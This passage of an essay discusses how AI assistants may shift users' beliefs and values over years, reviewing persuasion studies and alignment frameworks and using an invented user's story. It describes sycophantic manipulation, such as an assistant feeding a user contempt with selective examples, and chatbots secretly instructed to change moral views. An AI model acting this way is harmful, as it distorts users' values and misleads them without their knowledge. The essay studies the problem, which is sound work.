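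The researchers also looked for signs that damage had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the AI had written. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. If the cases of distorted beliefs were spread evenly, someone who has three conversations a day would have one about every two years, but the cases probably cluster among vulnerable users.

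Sharma and colleagues found no user whose value judgements had actually been distorted, but this is very little evidence about long-term change. They examined one conversation at a time and could detect damage only if the user expressed it there. If an assistant had delayed Maren's loss of faith by two years, no single conversation would contain the evidence. They compare the problem to people losing themselves in a relationship and realising it only years later.

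Users rated conversations with disempowerment potential more favourably than average. They also gave above-average ratings when they had adopted false beliefs, but well below-average ratings when they had taken actions they regretted. Training on such ratings could therefore reward an assistant for misleading people without their noticing. In a test of one reward model, however, selecting the answers it scored highest barely changed how often replies were disempowering. In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, the risk of disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not explain the rise, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

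### Opinions, judgements and values

Experiments on persuasion have run for longer, but most concern opinions on particular questions. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues found that short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many participants would probably welcome that change. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested political opinions in Britain, where 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), 2,782 people rated their attitudes again five to ten months after the conversation, and AI's effect was still detectable but had shrunk to 14% of its original size.

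If a persuasive effect faded at a constant rate, with 39% left after one month, less than 0.01% would be left after ten. The 14% therefore suggests that most of the effect fades quickly and a small part lasts, although the two figures come from different experiments on different topics. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on behaviour too, but noted that effects on attitudes and behaviour do not always correspond.

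Values are harder to change, or at least the changes are harder to detect. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 200 American adults reasoned about decisions, some of them with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as a thinking partner. All three chatbots shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns, though nobody had told the chatbots to favour any direction. The shift had receded by the next task. A brief shift can still matter if someone makes a lasting decision during it. If Maren had accepted the manager's job at the end of such a conversation, her priorities might have returned to normal soon afterwards, but she would still have had the job.

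*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more durable effect. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their minds, and four others with one that avoided moral topics. Where the first chatbot argued for leniency, average ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and to 6.81 two weeks later. Where it argued for strictness, they rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and to 4.67 two weeks later. Ratings of the other cases hardly changed.

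The design makes these numbers hard to trust. The chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below, so it always pushed ratings toward the midpoint, which is also where extreme ratings tend to drift by chance. Ratings of the comparison cases averaged about 5.5, so they would show little of this drift. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out chance drift as the explanation. They also say the effects grew over the two weeks, but ratings just after the conversation did not differ significantly from those at follow-up.

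Even taken at face value, the result is about people's verdicts on particular cases. Their views on how severely to punish the same acts changed much less consistently. If their general view of fairness had shifted, their verdicts on cases the chatbot never discussed would probably have shifted too, but verdicts on those comparison cases stayed the same. Someone can become more forgiving of one manager's nephew and still value fairness as much as before.

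### The lock-in hypothesis

All these experiments study only the AI's influence on the person. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) also consider the person's influence on the AI. They propose that AI systems learn people's beliefs, repeat them back, and then learn them again from people who have become more confident, until a population settles on beliefs that evidence can no longer shift.

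Their mathematical model concerns beliefs about a fact, but it shows clearly how one user could fool herself. Suppose Maren believes her savings plan is a good one and says so. Her assistant absorbs the belief and later tells her that the plan suits her. She takes this as a second opinion, although it is her own opinion coming back, and so counts the same evidence twice. Let $a$ be how far the assistant trusts what she says and $b$ how far she trusts the assistant, where 1 means as much as one's own belief. Each round trip multiplies the echo by $ab$, so her own evidence ends up with a weight of

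$$1 + ab + (ab)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - ab}$$

If both trust levels are one half, she counts it 1.33 times, and if $ab$ is 0.9, ten times. When $ab$ is above 1, the sum grows without limit, and Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs then fail to converge on the truth, however much new evidence arrives.

A population crosses the threshold more easily, because one AI system collects echoes from all its users. With 100 users the condition is $100ab > 1$, so trust of just over a tenth on each side is enough. With one user, $ab$ must exceed 1. This could happen with a personal assistant, which might well treat its user as the best authority on herself. That puts $a$ near 1, so the condition is met roughly when she trusts the assistant more than her own judgement. Some of the Claude users in the 2025 sample told it that it knew better than they did. The proof leaves out fact-checking, other people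 and anything the assistant knows from elsewhere, all of which would weaken the echo.

Evidence from real use is only suggestive. Qiu and colleagues studied a year of messages that 167,062 people sent to ChatGPT through another website. In messages about morality, politics and religion, the variety of subjects fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. Trends in variety also turned downwards when new versions of the models arrived. This would fit a feedback loop in which models are trained on what users write and then influence those users, but the researchers don't know why the downturns happened and call the evidence early-stage.

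Their closest look at individuals covers the most active 1% of users. After each new version, the same person's messages became less varied on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant. A user's messages can also become less varied without their values being locked in. In the months after her daughter's birth, Maren might ask her assistant about little except sleep, even though her values could be changing faster than at any other time in the five years.

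## Which influence on a user's values is acceptable?

Teachers, therapists and advisers set out to change people, and users ask assistants to do all three jobs. If a developer banned every influence on a user's values, the assistant could not help someone learn to enjoy exercise or care less about status. Kanwal and Tran point out that some institutions exist to shape what people want. Schools try to make children fairer and more tolerant, and public health campaigns try to make smokers want to quit. Few people object to either, even though schools don't ask children for their consent.

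Even an assistant that tries to stay neutral will have some influence. Kanwal and Tran cite a classic experiment in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read its death rate, though the odds were the same. Maren's assistant has to phrase its questions somehow, so its developer needs a way to tell acceptable influence from unacceptable influence.

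Two invented episodes from the year after Maren leaves the church will serve as tests. In the first, she dislikes how often she snaps at her daughter, and she asks the assistant to help her become a patient person, even when nobody is watching. The assistant suggests exercises and asks her each evening how they went. After a year, she is calmer and cares less about efficiency.

In the second, she complains to the assistant about a former friend from church. The assistant has learned that she likes agreement, so it replies with true examples of hypocritical churchgoers, and it finds more each time she complains. After a year she feels contempt for religious people in general, including her mother. She did not ask for this change, and the developer did not intend it.

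### Asking her afterwards

One standard is later endorsement, under which an influence was acceptable if Maren is glad of it once she has changed. This standard allows changes that she could not have judged in advance. The year of patience exercises meets it, as it should, because she looks back on that year with relief.

Unfortunately, it gives the same result for the contempt, because Maren now thinks the assistant opened her eyes. The influence changed the standards she judges it by, so her approval is poor evidence that it was fair. Suppose people approve of 90% of the changes produced in them by fair influence and 80% of those produced by manipulation. If the two kinds of influence were equally likely to begin with, her approval raises the chance that the influence on her was fair from 50% to only 53%.

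The assistant could first tell her how the change came about, including that it had picked only examples that agreed with her. If approval then fell to 30% among manipulated users but stayed at 90% among fairly influenced ones, her endorsement would raise the chance that the influence was fair to 75%. On these invented numbers, disclosure helps a good deal, but it can't settle the matter. The adoptive father in Pettigrew's example stayed glad after he learned that the government had manipulated him.

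A stricter version would also require approval from Maren's earlier self, much as the unambiguous desirability test does. At 31, Maren would certainly have rejected the contempt. She would also have rejected the loss of her faith, which came after much reading and arguing with herself. This rule would have required an assistant to withhold an honest answer about theology if it expected the answer to weaken her faith.

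### Limiting the path of change

Kanwal and Tran call their alternative *Constructive Alignment*. It puts limits on how a person's preferences may develop over a whole course of interaction, instead of relying on one verdict at the end. Their model records five things at each step $t$:

- $x_t$, the state of the world, including the person's situation
- $\theta_t$, her preferences, in layers that run from passing wants through goals and identity to values
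- $b_t$, her beliefs about the world
- $a_t$, the AI's action
- $m_t$, the *interaction structure*, meaning how the AI presents information, frames options or asks for input

The world, her preferences and her beliefs then change together. The probability of each combination at the next step depends on all five things at the current step.

A DR-MDP puts beliefs and preferences into a single cognitive state. Keeping them apart makes it possible to distinguish telling Maren a fact from changing what she cares about, although the system has to infer both. The model also separates what the AI learned to do from what its designers built. A reply that flatters Maren's opinion is an action by the assistant, while a large "more like this" button under the reply is interaction structure, which is the designers' responsibility.

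The system tries to maximise an estimate of her well-being over the whole course $\tau$, but it may use only policies that satisfy five constraints. Kanwal and Tran chose these constraints themselves and say that other choices would be possible, although the name they use, *meta-preferences*, suggests that the constraints are the user's own.

| Constraint | What it requires | What somebody still has to choose |
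|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between her layers of preference stays within a limit | A measure of conflict and the limit |
| Reflective endorsement | At the end, she has little wish that things had gone differently | Which alternatives count, how to find out, and the limit |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay near where a baseline policy would have left them | The baseline, a measure of distance and two limits |
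| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that feed her preferences don't grow | A standard of evidence and a measure of error |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it protects her future options | A measure of options, and how strongly to favour them |

For **inner coherence**, let $D_t$ be the disagreement between layers at step $t$, given her situation and beliefs at the time. It is high if, say, her wants favour shouting while her values favour patience. The constraint is

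$$D_0 + \gamma D_1 + \gamma^2 D_2 + \dots + \gamma^T D_T \leq \varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$$

where $T$ is the last step, $\gamma$ can discount later conflict and $\varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$ is the amount the developer will tolerate.

This does not work very well on Maren's two episodes. Suppose that before she asks for help, her impatience bothers her only slightly, giving a disagreement of 0.1 a month. Trying to change raises it to 0.5, and it then falls by 0.1 each month until it reaches zero. With no discounting, the total disagreement is 1.5. If she stays impatient, the total is 1.2 over one year and 2.4 over two. A limit of 1.3 over one year would forbid the help she asked for, while a limit of 2 over two years would require some change and allow the help.

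Her growing contempt, however, reduces the conflict. At first her resentment clashes with her belief in tolerance, but the layers come to agree as that belief fades. Kanwal and Tran describe coherence mainly as bringing goals back into line with deeper commitments, as when someone who works long hours for their family's sake cuts back because the hours are hurting the family. But their formula doesn't specify which layer should change, so a person who lives up to her values and a person who lowers them count as equally coherent.

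For **reflective endorsement**, the constraint is

$$J_{\text{refl}}(\tau) = D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \leq \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

where $D_{\text{refl}}$ is high if she would, looking back, prefer some readily available change to what happened. The symbol to notice is $\theta_T$, her preferences at the final step. Only the last Maren gets a say, so this constraint has the same weakness as asking her afterwards, and as the final reward objective. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the result depends on when one asks, and mention endorsement over a period as an alternative. A period that began before the complaints did would at least include a Maren who still liked her former friends.

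The constraint on **bounded influence** is the main protection against manipulation. It compares her expected preferences under the assistant's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

The sum of these gaps must stay within a budget, and each gap must stay below a cap. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how fast the assistant changes someone, but as written it limits how large the gap may be at any moment. The same cap therefore applies to a change that took ten years and one that took a weekend.

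Over a long enough period, any fixed budget forbids any lasting influence, however welcome, unless the baseline would eventually have produced it too. Suppose the assistant moves Maren two points towards patience, on some scale, and the change lasts. The gap between her and the baseline then adds two points every week, so a budget of 100 runs out in 50 weeks even if the assistant doesn't influence her again. Comparing averages can also miss influence, because a policy equally likely to harden or soften her views by the same amount can have the same expected result as leaving her alone.

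A different baseline can fix the patience problem. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor. If the baseline for Maren's request is a good human coach, the assistant can change her as much as the coach would have. If the baseline for her complaints is an assistant that listens without supplying examples, the drift into contempt uses up the budget. Both verdicts seem right, but they depend on someone choosing a separate baseline for each conversation. Kanwal and Tran also concede that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when someone's existing path involves addiction or violence.

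**Epistemic integrity** handles Maren's contempt better than the other constraints do. If the examples the assistant selects over a year lead her to overestimate how many churchgoers are hypocrites, it has violated the constraint even though each example was true. A developer could also test for this without knowing what her values ought to be. But the constraint covers only factual error. If Maren's contempt rests on the judgement that faith is a form of cowardice, there may be no factual error to correct.

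**Empowerment** would require the assistant to avoid helping her do things that are hard to undo while it is unsure what she wants. For example, it might suggest that she wait a day before sending an angry letter to her mother. Kanwal and Tran give no formula for this constraint, and they present the framework as a starting point, with the measures and limits left open. They also argue that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, which is sensible, since an assistant that only books flights needs hardly any of them.

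### Judging how the change came about

Another approach judges a change in someone's values by how it happened, regardless of how large it is. In the essay series *The Value Change Problem*, Ammann (2023) argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann borrows the term *legitimacy* from political philosophy, where it concerns an institution's procedures more than its results. Just as an election can be legitimate even if the worse candidate wins, a change in values can be legitimate even if someone else thinks the new values are worse.

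In each of Ammann's examples, someone comes to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. Finley watches what a recommendation system suggests and becomes obsessed with jazz within weeks. Most people will find Daniel's change unproblematic and Elsa's alarming, although both end up loving the same music. Ammann's explanation is that Daniel directed the process himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any point. Finley's case falls somewhere between the two. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley did not set out to change, and the system served a company's commercial interests.

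Maren's request for patience resembles Daniel's case. She chose the aim, she can see what the exercises are for, and she can skip them. She doesn't yet fully know what being patient will be like, but on Callard's account of aspiration, someone can reasonably pursue a value she only partly understands. Maren's contempt resembles Finley's jazz, because she could have closed the app at any time but didn't know there was anything to refuse.

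For an assistant, this standard amounts to three questions about its own conduct. Would the influence still work if Maren knew exactly what the assistant was doing? Is the assistant giving her reasons she can examine, or just repetition and approval? Can she say no without losing help she needs elsewhere? The patience exercises pass. The one-sided examples fail on openness, because they would be much less persuasive if each came with a note that the assistant had left out the examples pointing the other way.

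The standard of legitimacy rules out some good changes. Some people can change only if they give up the chance to back out, as when a drinker asks a clinic to keep her in for a month. Ammann accepts this loss and thinks that the alternative risks much worse. Ordinary change poses a more awkward problem, because much of it isn't especially self-directed. People who move to a new town or job often pick up the values around them without noticing, and few would call all of that illegitimate. To allow it, the standard can't treat unnoticed influence as wrong in itself. Perhaps such influence becomes wrong when one party can see and steer the process and the other can't, which is close to Maren's position with an assistant that holds years of notes about her.

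The legitimacy standard also doesn't limit which values a user can reach through an honest process. A user could argue her way to cruelty, fully aware of what she was doing, with an assistant that answered every question fairly. But the standard has a practical advantage over the others, because an assistant can check whether it is being open and even-handed today. A user can endorse a change only after it has happened, and nobody yet knows how to measure a budget of influence.

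Ammann also claims that preventing legitimate value change is wrong. If so, an assistant can't avoid blame by sticking to a user's old values. Maren's assistant may have wronged her in this way when it drafted the warm note for her Easter donation.

### Acting as a good assistant would

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should work out what a good assistant does, and treat the user's preferences as information that helps the assistant do it. They argue that RLHF already works roughly this way, because its raters apply a general standard of good answers. They propose making such norms explicit and extending them to users who change.

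One proposal sketches four norms for a good assistant. First, the assistant doesn't presume to know what a user wants, and is wary of assuming that a preference in one part of her life applies in another. Second, when a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options without pretending to know which is best. Third, it puts her values ahead of a passing request when the two conflict, and lets those values grow through exploration, reflection, deliberate effort or even drift, while avoiding manipulating or restricting them. Fourth, it respects other people, so it might try to talk an angry user out of hurting someone, and might refuse to help her do it.

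The last norm also covers Maren's mother, who has to live with the contempt, while later endorsement, Constructive Alignment's constraints and legitimacy concern only Maren. The patience exercises fit the assistant's role because Maren asked it to act as a coach, and coaches change people in the way their clients request. If the assistant had used the evening questions to make her more ambitious at work, it would have overstepped that role, even if she had ended up pleased.

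The norms give less clear guidance about the drift. Since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept drift as one of the ways values can properly change, the assistant need not stop Maren from souring on religion. It must avoid manipulating her, which returns us to the original question of whether agreeable replies count as manipulation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't easy to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate value change. Human roles don't fully settle the question either, because a general-purpose assistant can act as both friend and therapist in one evening. A friend may take Maren's side after a quarrel, but a therapist probably shouldn't.

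Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in the norms to negotiate them, and want standards that can be justified to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. They warn against simply counting votes, because if most of the people judging answers are insensitive to some kind of harm, the system will learn to cause it. They also suggest giving more weight to the people a harm affects most directly. For rules about discussing religion, those people might be both believers and people who have left a faith.

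Where real negotiation is impractical, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose norms that people would agree on if they could negotiate. This is easier, but someone has to decide what people would have agreed to, and currently that is usually the developer. A company that earns more when people use its product more is not a neutral judge of how much dependence they would accept. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar point about market pressure on developers, but they use it to argue against a single AI system that serves all of humanity.

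### What developers' published rules require

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a long description of how their models should behave. Neither company relies on just one of these standards.

In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic says it wants Claude to weigh people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, a condition meant to screen out approval that is merely habit. Someone who asks for working code may not want to learn how to write it, but when someone leans on Claude for emotional support, Claude should also encourage them to find other sources of support. Anthropic distinguishes manipulation from acceptable persuasion by the method used. Claude may persuade with evidence and sound argument, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing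 an influence, that is a sign that something has gone wrong.

That disclosure test would probably catch the examples of hypocritical churchgoers if the assistant applied it, because "I chose these because you like it when I agree" is uncomfortable to tell someone. But each reply in such a drift looks harmless on its own, so the assistant would have to review a year of its replies to see the pattern. The constitution also sets no numerical limit on how far Claude may shift a person's values in that time.

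OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes an October 2026 rewrite that organises the rules around five values, including human agency and faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This matters for dependence, because an assistant could satisfy every request and still leave its user less able to manage without it. The new version also explains how memories and past conversations should inform the model's estimate of what someone wants. For a user like Maren, those memories could include outdated preferences.

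Earlier OpenAI documents are closer to the role-based standard. OpenAI compared its models to "a high-integrity human assistant" who helps people make their own best decisions and avoids steering them with an agenda. In its *Model Spec* (2025), which the October version replaced, OpenAI also committed not to let its models be used to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. But it is easier to forbid an agenda than to prevent influence like that of the assistant that fed Maren's contempt, which had no agenda beyond pleasing her.

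Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text's philosophy much the same as the old one's. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Slow drift in a user's values is one of those cases, because a rule against manipulation is much harder to apply to the fortieth sympathetic reply than to a subliminal message.

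A model may not follow the rules its developer publishes. Anthropic states that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the constitution, and that the constitution covers its general-access models but not all its specialised ones. OpenAI said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, according to 凤凰网's report *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

Both companies write their own rules, so the worry about who sets the norms applies to them. OpenAI lets users direct the model only within limits set by OpenAI and then by the developer of each application. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026), who helped write Claude's constitution but was speaking personally, raised the possibility that such documents might one day go through official democratic processes. For now, outsiders can mostly just read the documents and object.

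A developer can also change an assistant's rules on influence during a long relationship. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz puts how and when Anthropic will amend the document ahead of the other open problems. Someone who keeps one assistant for five years will probably use it under several versions of these rules, and may have told it a great deal about herself under the first. The developer could at least tell her about each change, in the conversation and in plain words, before the assistant applies the new rules to her.
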